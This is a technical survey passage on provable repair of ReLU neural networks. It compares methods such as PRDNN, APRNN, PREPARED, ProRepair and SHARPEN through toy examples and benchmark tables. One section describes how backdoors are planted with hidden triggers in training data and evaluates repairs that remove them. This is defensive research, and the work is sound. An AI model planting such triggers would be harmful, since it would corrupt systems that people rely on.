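The first situation arises if the example network must output -1 at x = 1.1, -0.5 at x = 1.2 and -1 at x = 1.3. All three inputs lie on one piece, and no affine function takes all three values. REASSURE returns a network that does not produce these outputs, and it gives no warning. PRDNN cannot produce them either, but its linear-programming solver reports that there is no solution. APRNN may succeed, because it can use different reference inputs to put the three inputs on different pieces.

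Fu and Li's proof assumes one set of allowed outputs for all the faulty pieces. The collision-avoidance test fits this assumption, since the network had to advise a strong right turn on every piece. Image repairs generally don't, because different images need different labels. The objection therefore doesn't refute the theorem as stated, but it shows that the guarantee is narrower than "sound" suggests. In practice, the problem arises only if images with different labels share a piece or lie on neighbouring ones. The repaired network labelled all the photographs in Fu and Li's AlexNet test correctly.

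The guarantee also depends on how steeply the patches fade out. Fu and Li prove that a steep enough patch never turns a correct neighbouring piece into a faulty one, but they leave the question of how to calculate the required steepness to future work.

### APRNN's results

Tao and colleagues repaired 100 foggy digits with all three methods and measured generalisation on 9,000 others:

| Network | Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
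|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 100 units wide | APRNN | 1.3 points | 31.5 points | 5 s |
| | PRDNN | 2.1 points | 23.3 points | 187 s |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 490 s |
| 9 layers, 200 units wide | APRNN | 1.4 points | 24.7 points | 372 s |
| | PRDNN | 3.9 points | 6.6 points | 15 s |
| | REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 4.3 hours |

REASSURE's patches cover only the pieces that contain the repaired images, and the new foggy digits did not benefit from them. A lookup table of the 100 correct answers had the same drawdown and generalisation, and took less than a second to build. Each REASSURE patch also adds about 165,000 parameters to the smaller network, which originally has about 90,000.

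Fu and Li's tests made REASSURE look much better because they measured how well a repair preserves existing behaviour, not whether it helps with similar inputs. Thakur is an author of both PRDNN and APRNN, so neither comparison is independent.

APRNN's main advantage is that it can repair regions with many dimensions. In one test, Tao and colleagues rotated each of five foggy images of the digit 8 by seven different angles. The seven versions of each image were the corners of a region in which every point is a 784-pixel image. APRNN repaired all five regions in 59 seconds. PRDNN ran for 64 minutes on a set of two-dimensional samples from the same regions, and the repaired network still violated the requirement elsewhere in those regions. APRNN's proof covers all blends of an image's seven versions, but it doesn't cover the angles in between, because blending two rotated images doesn't produce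 an image at an intermediate angle. The only evidence for those angles comes from testing rotations of the same five images in one-degree steps, where accuracy rose from 36% to 99%.

APRNN also repaired an ACAS Xu network on the full five-dimensional regions of five properties, including property 8. Tao and colleagues divided these regions into 27,600 simplices, which are five-dimensional shapes with six corners each. The repair took 102 seconds. Listing the original network's linear pieces in these regions would have been infeasible, but APRNN only had to make each simplex fit within one linear piece of the repaired network.

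Tao and colleagues call the resulting network provably safe, meaning that it satisfies the five properties. One of these is property 2, whose violations turned out to be acceptable. They do not report the drawdown of this repair. In a smaller test on 24 boxes, APRNN broke 0.6% of the inputs that the original network had handled correctly and fixed all of the roughly 170,000 known violations outside the boxes. PRDNN, working from sampled points, broke 0.45% and fixed 92.6%.

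In tests on two large image classifiers, with 60 million and 144 million parameters, APRNN corrected 50 images at a time in 32 to 61 minutes, with a drawdown of at most 1.3 points. PRDNN ran out of memory in these tests. Networks repaired by APRNN also run as fast as the originals. A small digit classifier processed 10,000 images in 0.2 seconds both before and after APRNN's repair, but took 0.35 seconds after PRDNN's.

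APRNN works less well with activation functions that have few linear parts. Hardswish is linear only below -3 and above 3, so APRNN has to push every unit's sum out of the range in between. Repairing 100 foggy digits lowered accuracy on clean digits by 25 points in a network with Hardswish and by 42 points with GELU.

The number of corners also limits APRNN. When Tao and colleagues let 16 pixels of a digit vary independently, the box had 65,536 corners and the repair took 3 hours and 40 minutes. A box that lets every pixel of an image vary has far too many corners for APRNN to handle.

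## Repair guided by output bounds and preimages

PRDNN needs a list of the linear pieces in a region, and APRNN needs a list of the region's corners. If every pixel of a digit may vary, both lists are far too long. Output bounds require neither list, so they make repair possible on regions with hundreds of dimensions. A tool can use the bounds to check a repair afterwards or to choose the new weights.

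### Find, repair, verify, repeat

The simplest approach combines a verifier with any repair method that works on single inputs:

1. Search the region for a counterexample.
2. Change the weights so that the network handles every counterexample found so far correctly.
3. Repeat until the verifier proves the property.

If the loop ends with a proof, the repair method needs no guarantee of its own, and even fine-tuning becomes a provable repair. Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (2024), built several such loops to compare with their own method. To save time, these loops first search quickly for counterexamples and call the verifier only if they find none. One loop repairs the network with DL2, a training method that penalizes violations of the property. Another uses APRNN on the counterexamples.

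### When the loop ends

The loop can run forever, even on the small example network. Suppose the output must stay at or above -0.8 on [0.5, 1.5], and the repair may change only w, the weight into the first unit, which starts at 1. For any w between 0 and 1, the output is lowest at x = 1, where it equals -w. Any w from 0 to 0.8 therefore works. But suppose each repair makes the smallest change that fixes the latest counterexample, and each new counterexample lies halfway between the previous one and x = 1:

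| Round | Counterexample | New w | Output at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.889 | -0.889 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.842 | -0.842 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.821 | -0.821 |
| 4 | 0.9875 | 0.810 | -0.810 |

The weight gets closer and closer to 0.8 but never reaches it.

A verifier that always returns the worst counterexample solves the problem here. At the start, every input from 1 to 1.5 is equally bad. If the verifier returns x = 1.5, the repair lowers w to 0.867. The worst input is then x = 1, and the next repair lowers w to 0.8, which satisfies the property.

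More generally, the loop must end if all counterexamples come from a fixed, finite list and each repair also handles the earlier ones, since no counterexample can then appear twice. This holds if the repair changes only the last layer and the verifier always returns the worst key point, because the linear pieces stay where they are. Edits to earlier layers can move the pieces and so change the list of key points. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) proved that the loop ends for some simpler models and showed that it need not end in general, but they left the question open for neural networks.

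A safety margin often helps. If each repair in the table aimed for -0.79 instead of -0.8, the loop would end after four rounds. Tools also set a time limit, but a loop that reaches it ends without a proof.

### PREPARED: bounds with unknown weights

Tao and Thakur's own method, PREPARED, needs no loop. It writes the output bounds as linear inequalities in which the new weights are unknowns. It then adds the requirement on the outputs and solves a linear program for the smallest change to the weights.

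Ordinary linear relaxation doesn't work here, because it needs numerical limits on each unit's sum before it can draw a line above the ReLU. If the weights can still change, those limits are unknown. PREPARED therefore uses a different set of inequalities. For an input x between the known numbers l and u, and an unknown weight w, the product wx is largest at one end of the range and smallest at the other. Which end is which depends on the sign of w. PREPARED covers both cases by introducing an upper bound p and a lower bound q:

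p ≥ wl and p ≥ wu
q ≤ wl and q ≤ wu

Adding up these bounds and the bias gives an upper bound S_U and a lower bound S_L on the unit's sum. The bounds on the ReLU's output, V_U and V_L, then follow from

V_U ≥ S_U and V_U ≥ 0
V_L = c S_L, for a fixed number c from 0 to 1.

All of this is linear because l and u are known. In the next layer, however, the inputs lie between V_L and V_U, which are themselves unknown. An unknown weight there would multiply an unknown bound, so PREPARED keeps the weights of later layers fixed:

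| Layer | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first edited layer | Fixed | Fixed |
| First edited layer | Free | Free |
| Later layers | Fixed | Free |

An ordinary bound-propagation tool computes the range of values entering the first edited layer, so the linear program has to describe only that layer and the ones after it. This keeps the program manageable for large networks. Its size grows polynomially with the size of the layers it describes.

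PREPARED can also handle tanh and some other smooth functions. If there are several properties, it adds a set of inequalities for each. For an either-or condition such as ACAS Xu property 8, it uses a mixed-integer program.

### Why PREPARED can miss a repair

Any solution to PREPARED's inequalities satisfies the property throughout the region, so the method is sound. But some networks satisfy the property without satisfying the inequalities, because the bounds are looser than the true range.

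Lowering the weight into the first unit of the example network from 1 to 0.8, as PRDNN did, keeps the output y between -0.8 and -0.4 on [0.5, 1.5]. PREPARED rejects this repair because it treats the two units as independent. It bounds the first unit's output between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second's, at best, between 0 and 0.5, so it can only bound y between -1.2 and 0.1.

If we take c = 1 for the first unit and c = 0 for the second, one of the smallest changes that PREPARED accepts is:

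- lower the weight into the first unit from 1 to 0.4
- lower the weight into the second unit from 1 to 0.67
- lower the output bias from 0 to -0.2.

The second unit is then off throughout the region, and the output is -0.4x - 0.2, which falls from -0.4 to -0.8. The repair is correct, but the changes add up to 1.13, compared with 0.2 for the repair that PREPARED rejected.

For a single property, the inequalities always have a solution unless the user limits the size of the changes. One solution is to set the weights of the first edited layer to zero and choose the biases so that the output is always the same permitted value. With several properties, one fixed output may not satisfy them all, and PREPARED may then find no solution even though a repair exists.

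### Results on verification benchmarks

Tao and Thakur used 12 of the 15 problem sets from the 2022 verification competition. They left out two because their program did not yet support the sigmoid function, and a third because computing the bounds for its large image classifier took too much memory. They then looked for properties that the networks violated. The time limit was ten minutes for each problem with a single property and one hour for each problem in which the network had to satisfy all its properties at once.

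| Problems | Number | PREPARED | Loop with DL2 | Loop with APRNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single property: ACAS Xu | 47 | 47 | 0 | 5 |
| Single property: learned controllers | 103 | 103 | 103 | 84 |
| Single property: other networks | 273 | 273 | 82 | 28 |
| Single property: total | 423 | 423 | 185 | 117 |
| All properties | 66 | 62 | 45 | 48 |

PREPARED solved most of the problems within ten seconds and needed at most 45 seconds for any single property.

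The loops' poor results on ACAS Xu are partly due to the time limit. The loops solved almost none of the single-property problems, but in the all-properties test, which used hour-long runs, they repaired 38 and 40 of the 42 faulty networks. The all-properties task is harder because a network that satisfies all its properties also satisfies each one separately.

A more serious limitation is that Tao and Thakur could not measure accuracy, because the competition does not supply test data. A network that gives the same output for every input can satisfy any single property, so the 423 successes do not show that the repaired networks are still useful. PREPARED looks for the smallest change to the weights, but a small change can still greatly reduce accuracy.

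### Results on photographs and a physical model

Tao and Thakur measured accuracy in a test on image classifiers. They chose 50 foggy photographs that a network with 17 million parameters misclassified. The repaired network had to label each one correctly, even if every colour value changed by up to 0.5/255. They also counted correct answers on 200 versions of the same photographs with different amounts of fog. The original accuracy on ordinary photographs was 79.2%. SABR and STAPS are training methods designed to make networks provably robust.

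| Method | Photographs repaired | Accuracy afterwards | Other foggy versions correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREPARED | 50 of 50 | 75.3% | 189 of 200 | 88 s |
| Loop with DL2 | 50 of 50 | 73.6% | 197 of 200 | 80 min |
| Loop with SABR | 50 of 50 | 57.1% | 200 of 200 | 38 s |
| Loop with STAPS | 50 of 50 | 57.4% | 197 of 200 | 15 s |
| APRNN | 5 of 50 | 79.0% | 113 of 200 | 20 s |

PREPARED preserved accuracy best among the methods that repaired all 50 photographs, but it generalised slightly less well than the loops. This gap was larger on a network with 52 million parameters and more classes, where PREPARED got 149 of the 200 foggy versions right and the loops got 190 to 192. But PREPARED reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 0.7 points, compared with 6 to 9 points for the loops. PREPARED also works on BERT, a language model.

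PREPARED can also enforce physical laws. Tao and Thakur trained a network to predict the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle, then edited it to conserve mass for every input in the convex hull of the training data. The violation of mass conservation on test data fell from about 10^-5 to about 10^-12, the same as in the simulation that produced the data. The network's overall prediction error rose from 0.26% to 0.50%.

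### ProRepair: moving features into a box

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, which also uses output bounds but chooses the new weights by gradient descent. ProRepair divides the network into two parts. The early layers turn an input into a list of numbers called *features*, and the last few layers turn the features into an output. ProRepair edits only the early layers.

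For the last layers, the preimage of the allowed outputs is the set of all features that lead to a correct answer. Computing this whole set would be too slow, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it:

1. Run the faulty input through the early layers and put a small box around its features.
2. Use linear relaxation to compute lower bounds on how well the outputs in the box meet each requirement.
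3. If the bounds prove that the whole box is correct, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the centre of the box to the corner where the bounds on the unproven requirements are best, and return to step 2.

In the small example, the outputs of the two hidden units can serve as the features. At x = 1.5 the features are (1.5, 0.5) and the output is -1, below the lower limit of -0.8. A box extending 0.1 in each direction around this point contains outputs from -1.2 to -0.8. Moving the box's centre to the corner with the highest output, (1.4, 0.6), changes the range to -1 to -0.6. A second move, to (1.3, 0.7), gives a range of -0.8 to -0.4, so every point in the box now meets the limit.

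ProRepair then adjusts the early layers to reduce the distance between the input's features and the centre of the box. It does not use the distance to the nearest point of the box, because this distance and its gradient shrink towards zero near the surface, so training could stall with the features just outside. If the distance to the centre is no more than the box's radius, the features are inside the box and the output is correct.

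Ma and colleagues also tried a single target point found by gradient descent, without a box. This preserved accuracy about equally well, but the repairs generalised less to similar inputs. They say repairs with a box generalise better partly because all the features around the centre of a box also lead to correct answers.

### From single inputs to whole regions

Repairing one input rarely repairs a whole region. In the example, plain gradient steps can stop when the features at x = 1.5 reach (1.4, 0.6), where the output is exactly -0.8. But the graph now bends near x = 0.93, where the output is still about -0.85.

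For a region, ProRepair therefore runs its own version of the loop. It computes linear bounds for the whole network and uses them to predict the worst input. Because the bounds are approximate, it runs the network on this input to check that the output is wrong. It repairs the confirmed counterexamples and computes the bounds again. If they still do not prove the property, it cuts the region in half and continues with both halves, where the bounds are tighter.

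To decide which input range to halve, ProRepair gives each input i the score

(u_i - l_i) × (sum of |w_i| over the requirements not yet proved),

where u_i - l_i is the width of the range and w_i is the input's coefficient in the bound for each requirement. An input with a wide range gets a low score if it hardly affects the output. On ACAS Xu, this rule led to 36 successful repairs out of 36, with 150 subregions on average. Always halving the widest range led to 34 successes and needed 358 subregions.

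ProRepair returns a network only if the verifier has proved the property on every subregion. It stops without returning one once there are more than 10,000 subregions, or earlier if it cannot repair one of the counterexamples. Like PREPARED, it can therefore fail even when a repair exists.

### ProRepair's results

For a finite list of inputs, running the repaired network is enough to prove that the repair worked. The more interesting question is what happens to other inputs. In one test, Ma and colleagues repaired a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units on 100 foggy digits:

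| Method | Drawdown | Generalisation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRepair | 1.8 points | 58.7 points | 1.4 s |
| APRNN | 2.6 points | 33.0 points | 159 s |
| PRDNN | 6.9 points | 6.8 points | 5.3 s |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 35 min |

Fog was one of the types of damage where ProRepair had the largest advantage. Across 15 types of damage and three networks, ProRepair averaged 85% accuracy on damaged digits outside the repair set, compared with 72% for APRNN and 67% for PRDNN.

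ProRepair's main advantage on regions is that it avoids listing their corners. APRNN does list them, so when 16 pixels of a digit may vary, it has to solve a linear program with over a billion coefficients, which takes more than 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory. APRNN repaired 18 of 20 such regions, and one repair reduced accuracy by 20 points. ProRepair repaired all 20 in less than a second each.

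The number of dimensions it can handle depends on the verifier. Ma and colleagues tried 50 regions of each size on a photograph classifier, with two ways of computing the bounds:

| Inputs allowed to vary | Repaired with linear relaxation | Repaired with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 49 |
| 60 | 49 | 39 |
| 100 | 48 | 11 |
| 160 | 41 | 0 |

ProRepair also repaired 49 of 50 regions in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary, though each by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a hundredth of the change allowed in the 16-pixel test.

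On ACAS Xu, ProRepair repaired all 36 networks for property 2, in 4.4 seconds on average, while APRNN repaired eight. APRNN's failures may be partly due to how Ma and colleagues divided the region: they used just over 500 parts, whereas Tao and colleagues had used 27,600 for five properties.

Ma and colleagues also made property 2 stricter. Their version requires "clear of conflict" to have the best score, while the original only forbids it from having the worst. A network that always advised "clear of conflict" would satisfy this version. No one measured drawdown, either here or for PREPARED's results on the competition problems. The data used to train and test the ACAS Xu networks are not public.

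### No comparison with PREPARED

Ma and colleagues describe APRNN, PRDNN and REASSURE as the only provable repair methods that scale to medium-sized networks. They did not test or cite PREPARED, which had appeared the year before. Tao and Thakur had already used it to repair 42 faulty ACAS Xu networks, each for all of its properties at once. ProRepair's 36 repairs against APRNN's 8 therefore show an advantage over APRNN, but not over the best method available. The success rates of PREPARED and ProRepair can't be used to tell which is better, because the two teams used different requirements and time limits.

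### ProF: fairness for selected people

ProF, the fairness repair method of Ma and colleagues, starts with a list of people whom the network may treat unfairly. Each person on the list forms a group with everyone similar to them. Gradient descent first adjusts the early layers so that similar people have similar features, using some of the original training data to preserve accuracy. A mixed-integer program then finds the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in each group the same decision. One on/off variable per group determines whether that decision is yes or no.

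The result depends on how tightly ProF can bound the features. In one example, two features can each range from 0 to 14, and the network approves a person if

1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2 ≥ 0.

A method that uses only these ranges must allow for both features being 14 at once, although no person in the group has both values. The two weights then have to change by a total of 0.129. ProF instead bounds each feature by a formula in the person's attributes. These formulas imply that h_1 + h_2 is at most 19.6, so a total change of 0.098 is enough.

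The formulas make the optimisation harder because unknown weights multiply unknown features. ProF solves this with *linear programming duality*, which replaces the search for the worst features with a second linear program with the same optimal value. The features do not appear in this second program, so no two unknowns multiply each other.

The guarantee covers only the people on the list and those similar to them. For everyone else, the evidence is empirical. Unfairness fell by an average of 96% on the full datasets and 93% across the input space, compared with 71% and 73% for the best earlier method.

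### PatchPro: a separate patch for each region

*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces PatchPro, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra network, called a patch, for each region that needs repair. The region is usually a box around a known image. When an input arrives, the program checks which regions contain it and adds the outputs of the matching patches to the original output.

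PatchPro trains each patch with a loss based on the verifier's bounds. For every wrong class, the verifier computes an upper bound on how far that class's score can exceed the correct class's score anywhere in the box. The loss is the sum of the positive bounds, so a loss of zero proves that the patched network classifies every input in the box correctly. If training does not bring the loss to zero, PatchPro divides the box and continues.

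On handwritten digits, Chi and colleagues tested three networks with three box sizes and 50 to 1,000 images. In all 45 combinations, they report a 100% success rate and no drawdown. Success inside the boxes is a modest result because the program already knows the correct class for each box. A patch could add a large constant to that class's score, which would work like a lookup table with one entry per box.

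For an input outside every box, PatchPro applies all the patches trained for the class that the original network predicts. This may make the network more robust there, but PatchPro doesn't guarantee it. If the original prediction is wrong, PatchPro may apply the wrong patches.

The abstract claims provable repair in 100% of cases on several high-dimensional datasets, but the version for large networks does not have this guarantee. It attaches the patches to a late layer and estimates the range of features there by attacking the network and recording the results. Some images in the box may have features outside this range, so the bounds do not cover them.

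### REGLO: global robustness

Ordinary robustness properties apply to boxes around chosen inputs. *Global robustness* requires that any two inputs in a region that are at most δ apart have outputs that differ by at most ε. REGLO, a 2024 method from a group including Fu and Li, repairs networks that violate this property.

REGLO relies on the fact that if two inputs are at most δ apart and their outputs differ by more than ε, which violates the property, the slope must exceed ε/δ in magnitude somewhere between them. In a ReLU network the slope is constant on each linear piece, so REGLO can concentrate on the steep pieces. In the small example, with δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.5. The piece [0.5, 1] has a slope of -1 and breaks the property, while [1, 1.5] is flat and does not. REGLO then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the smallest weight change that provably repairs the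 faulty pieces it has identified.

Fairness between similar people is a special case of global robustness. Because scores can change gradually with age, a limit on the difference between similar people's scores can apply to everyone at once, unlike a rule that requires identical decisions.

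## Choosing which layer or neurons to change

Where a repair changes a network can matter as much as the repair method. When Sotoudeh and Thakur used PRDNN on the image classifier SqueezeNet, repairing the best layer caused a drawdown of under 6 points, while repairing the worst caused one of up to 59 points. To find a good layer, an engineer can repair each one in turn and compare the results. If that takes too long, or if only a few units should change, a score can help estimate which units are responsible for the fault.

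### Repairing each layer in turn

SqueezeNet has ten layers that PRDNN can edit. With 100, 200 or 400 misclassified photographs to correct, PRDNN found a repair in every layer. With all 752 photographs, it succeeded in only seven layers, because two provably had no repair and one took too long. The network has nine classes, so each photograph adds eight inequalities. For all 752, the weights of a single layer have to satisfy 6,016 inequalities at once.

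Sotoudeh and Thakur compared drawdown across layers in the run with 400 photographs. It was consistently low in the later layers and sometimes much higher in the earlier ones, so they suggest focusing on later layers when repairing classifiers of this kind. This evidence comes from one network. They used the same set of about 500 ordinary photographs to pick the best layer and to measure its drawdown, so the reported figure is slightly too favourable.

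Their digit classifier showed the opposite pattern. It has three layers, and PRDNN repaired the second and third separately, using lines from clean to foggy digits:

| Lines repaired | Drawdown, layer 2 | Drawdown, layer 3 | Generalisation, layer 2 | Generalisation, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 points | 5.7 points | 30.7 points | 32.1 points |
| 25 | 1.8 points | 5.5 points | 35.5 points | 38.3 points |
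| 50 | 2.6 points | 5.9 points | 38.3 points | 44.5 points |

Repairing the earlier layer caused less than half as much drawdown as repairing the last layer, but repairs to the last layer generalised slightly better and took seconds instead of minutes. The first layer was not tried, because it takes all 784 pixels as input and has too many weights for the linear program.

On ACAS Xu, PRDNN could repair only the last layer. That result depends on the stricter version of property 8 and on keeping the linear pieces fixed. Fine-tuning a single layer doesn't keep the pieces fixed or have to satisfy every inequality, but it also worked best near the output. Fine-tuning either of the last two layers fixed all the known counterexamples outside the repair set, while fine-tuning any earlier layer fixed fewer than 10% of them. However, Sotoudeh and Thakur used the same learning rate for every layer,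 so other settings might have helped the earlier ones.

### ProRepair's case for early layers

Ma and colleagues argue that provable repair should change the early layers, which compute the features, and leave the final layers unchanged. Their main evidence comes from *backdoors*. An attacker plants a backdoor by adding images with a hidden trigger, such as a small patch of pixels, to the training data. The trained network then classifies images normally unless they contain the trigger, in which case it outputs the class the attacker chose.

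In one backdoor repair, accuracy on ordinary images fell by almost 40% when APRNN changed the final layers and by 1.5% when ProRepair changed the early layers. Ma and colleagues plotted the features before and after the repairs and found that APRNN left the features unchanged but distorted the areas of feature space that lead to each class, so that these areas were no longer clearly separated. ProRepair kept the areas fixed and moved the features of the triggered images into the correct areas.

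They repeated the comparison in 28 settings, with 50 triggered images to repair in each. These are five of the results for accuracy on ordinary images:

| Network, images and attack | Original | ProRepair, early layers | PRDNN, late layers | APRNN, late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, photographs, patch with one target class | 93.6% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| ResNet18, photographs, patch with many target classes | 94.9% | 93.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% |
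| VGG11, photographs, patch with many target classes | 91.9% | 90.1% | 91.6% | failed |
| ResNet18, traffic signs, invisible trigger | 98.7% | 94.1% | 37.3% | 32.2% |
| VGG11, traffic signs, faint watermark | 97.6% | 96.7% | 8.4% | 5.4% |

In four of the 28 settings, all with the same set of photographs, at least one late-layer repair preserved more accuracy than ProRepair. In many others, late-layer repair made the network almost useless. ProRepair generalised much better in every setting. In the five settings above, it correctly classified 70% to 90% of new triggered images, compared with 7% to 37% for the late-layer repairs.

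### Why both studies can be right

Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the layer while keeping the method fixed, but Ma and colleagues varied both, so the gap between 40% and 1.5% can't be attributed to depth alone. APRNN uses a linear program, while ProRepair uses gradient descent. ProRepair can also change all the early layers, whereas PRDNN changes exactly one layer. Ma and colleagues did not run ProRepair's training procedure on the final layers, which would have been a fairer test of their explanation.

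Their claim that earlier provable methods can repair only the last few layers is too strong, because PRDNN had repaired all ten layers of SqueezeNet in the runs with up to 400 photographs.

Another study casts doubt on how much of the damage comes from late-layer repair itself. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested APRNN on a similar network, VGG13, with a watermark trigger and the same set of small photographs. Accuracy fell by only 1.7%, whereas in the closest test by Ma and colleagues, on VGG11, it fell from 91.5% to 42.6%. The requirements differed, however, because Ma and colleagues wanted the correct label for each triggered image, while Sun and colleagues measured only how often the network predicted the attacker's class. Sun and colleagues' numbers also call for some caution, because their results table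 lists an impossible 19.86% accuracy gain for another method on a network that started at 86.89%.

Some faults still need an early repair, because if two inputs produce the same values at some layer, no change after that layer can give them different outputs. For example, if we add one more unit, ReLU(y + 0.8), to the small example network, its output is 0 for every x from 0.8 to 1.5. No change after this last unit can keep the output at 0 for x = 0.9 while raising it to 0.1 for x = 1.4. Raising the weight into the second unit from 1 to about 1.214 can, but it also raises the output for every other x above 0.93.

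A backdoor can create this situation in a real network. If a triggered stop sign has nearly the same late features as a genuine speed-limit sign, relabelling one in the final layers tends to relabel the other. The difficult photographs in the SqueezeNet test, by contrast, had no common feature that caused the errors, so there was no single early mistake to undo. The best depth for a repair may therefore depend on where in the network the faulty inputs become indistinguishable from the correct ones.

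### One method tried at many depths

*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) tested a single method layer by layer on several networks. The method is meant to resist attacks that use adversarial examples, and it corrects the units' outputs while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Among these attacks, FGSM changes every pixel by one step in a harmful direction, PGD takes several smaller steps, and SIT works without access to the weights.

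The table gives accuracy under attack when DeepProv acted on one layer only:

| Network and attack | No repair | First layer | Last layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, FGSM | 5.3% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 63.7% (first of 3) |
| Digits, SIT | 53.3% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 72.0% (last of 3) |
| Photographs, FGSM | 11.1% | 14.3% | 11.6% | 58.2% (fifth of 7) |
| Photographs, PGD | 7.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 60.7% (fourth of 7) |
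| Malware detector | 0.05% | 77.2% | 45.7% | 77.2% (first of 10) |

Ben Hmida and colleagues conclude that early layers matter most, because an attack changes those layers first and the effect then spreads. This fits the malware detector and most of the digit results, but not the photograph classifier, ResNet18, where the middle layers were far better than the first for both FGSM and PGD. The best layer changed with the attack, even on the same network.

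Correcting all the layers of ResNet18 raised accuracy under FGSM to 64.7%, only 6.5 points higher than correcting the best single layer. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 87.9% to 84.5%. This loss was small partly because, on this network, DeepProv used a detector to apply the corrections only to suspected attacks.

### Active during a fault does not mean responsible for it

To choose which units to change, DeepProv runs the network on normal and attacked inputs and records the active units and the connections between them as graphs. A second network learns to tell graphs of normal inputs from graphs of attacked ones, with 99% accuracy. An explanation method then finds the units and connections that the second network relies on most.

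A unit that switches on only under attack becomes a candidate for silencing. For other selected units, DeepProv calculates a typical output r from normal inputs and moves the current output a towards it:

new a = a - α(a - r), with α between 0 and 1.

The best results came with α = 1, which replaces the output with the typical value.

Silencing the units that are active only during a fault can target the wrong units. In the small example, y = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(x - 1) must stay between -0.8 and -0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], and inputs above 0.8 are faulty. The second unit switches on only above 1, so it is active only on faulty inputs. The first unit is on for every input, so comparing how often it is on for correct and faulty inputs shows no difference.

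But silencing the second unit makes the fault worse. The output at x = 1.5 falls from -1 to -1.5, because this unit had been raising it. The successful PRDNN repair instead reduced the first unit's weight from 1 to 0.8.

DeepProv guards against such mistakes by testing every proposed action. Its score for an action is

(change in accuracy on normal inputs) + (average change in accuracy on attacked inputs).

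DeepProv discards actions that score zero or less. Silencing the second unit in the example would score zero, since the same 30% of inputs comply before and after. It then applies the remaining actions one after another and drops those that reduce the total. On the malware detector, some actions that helped on their own did harm when combined with others. The record of active units therefore identifies candidates, and testing them produces the gain in accuracy.

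### Intervening on a unit

Causal methods build the test into the score. Instead of observing when a unit is active, they set its output to a chosen value and measure what happens. The *average causal effect* of setting unit h to the value a is

E[y | do(h = a)] - E[y],

where E is the average over inputs and "do" means that the value is imposed from outside. Some versions compare with a different baseline.

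For x spread evenly over [0.5, 1.5], the example's average output is -0.875. Setting the second unit to 0 lowers the average to -1, an effect of -0.125, which is a change for the worse. Setting the first unit to 0.5 raises it to -0.375, an effect of 0.5. The comparison correctly identifies the first unit as the one to change, but holding that unit at 0.5 isn't the repair, because the output then rises above -0.4 for every x above 1.1.

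CARE, a 2022 method, uses average causal effects to find faulty units. It then adjusts their weights with *particle swarm optimisation*, a search in which many trial solutions move towards the best ones found so far. Vares and Johnson (2025) note in *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* that this search takes a lot of computation and that there is a trade-off between fixing the fault and keeping accuracy. A later method, CCBR, traces units' part in an error by considering what would happen if they were changed. It has similar problems, and it is unclear whether it works on large networks.

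Sun and colleagues tested CARE on backdoors. On VGG13, it reduced the attack's success rate by about 98% for all three triggers, though accuracy fell by 13.4% for one of them. On the larger VGG16, CARE searched for the faulty units for more than nine hours and reduced the success rate by less than 2%. Interventions give more relevant information than activity records, but each one requires running the network again, and a large network has many units to try.

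### Shapley values: comparing a faulty network with a clean one

The effect of one unit can depend on the state of the others. *Shapley values*, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging. Imagine changing the units one at a time from their baseline outputs to their actual outputs, and recording how much the network's output moves at each step. The Shapley value of unit j is its average step over all possible orders:

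φ_j = (1/n!) × the sum over all orders of [v(earlier units and j) - v(earlier units)],

where n is the number of units and v is the network's output with the listed units changed. Calculating this exactly is NP-hard, so SHARPEN, the method of Sun and colleagues, uses an approximation called Deep SHAP that needs a single backward pass.

SHARPEN calculates these values in the faulty network and in a clean version of it, for the same faulty input. The score of a unit is the size of the difference:

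C_j = |φ_j in the faulty network - φ_j in the clean network|.

A layer's score is the average of its units' scores. SHARPEN picks the highest-scoring layers, then the highest-scoring units within them.

In the small example, take x = 0.5 as the baseline and x = 1.5 as the faulty input. The first unit contributes -1 to the change in output and the second contributes 0.5. If the clean network is the one with a first weight of 0.8, its contributions are -0.8 and 0.5. The scores are 0.2 and 0, which correctly identify the first unit.

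SHARPEN works well in its backdoor tests because it uses the clean network from before the attack as its reference. Someone who still has that network could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

On VGG16, the last two layers had the highest scores, followed by some late convolutional layers. The backdoor may still start earlier, because a difference that begins in an early layer also changes the inputs to later layers and can show up most strongly at the end.

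SHARPEN repairs the chosen units with CMA-ES, a search that draws random changes to the weights and shifts towards the combinations that work best. The quantity it minimises includes the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. To check whether the ranking matters, Sun and colleagues ran the same search on the highest-ranked units, on random ones and on the lowest-ranked ones:

| Fault | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
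|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success, VGG13 | -99.1% | -0.5% | -0.1% |
| Adversarial attack success, VGG13 | -95.0% | -0.5% | -0.7% |
| Unfairness by race, income data | -90.8% | -36.4% | -16.7% |

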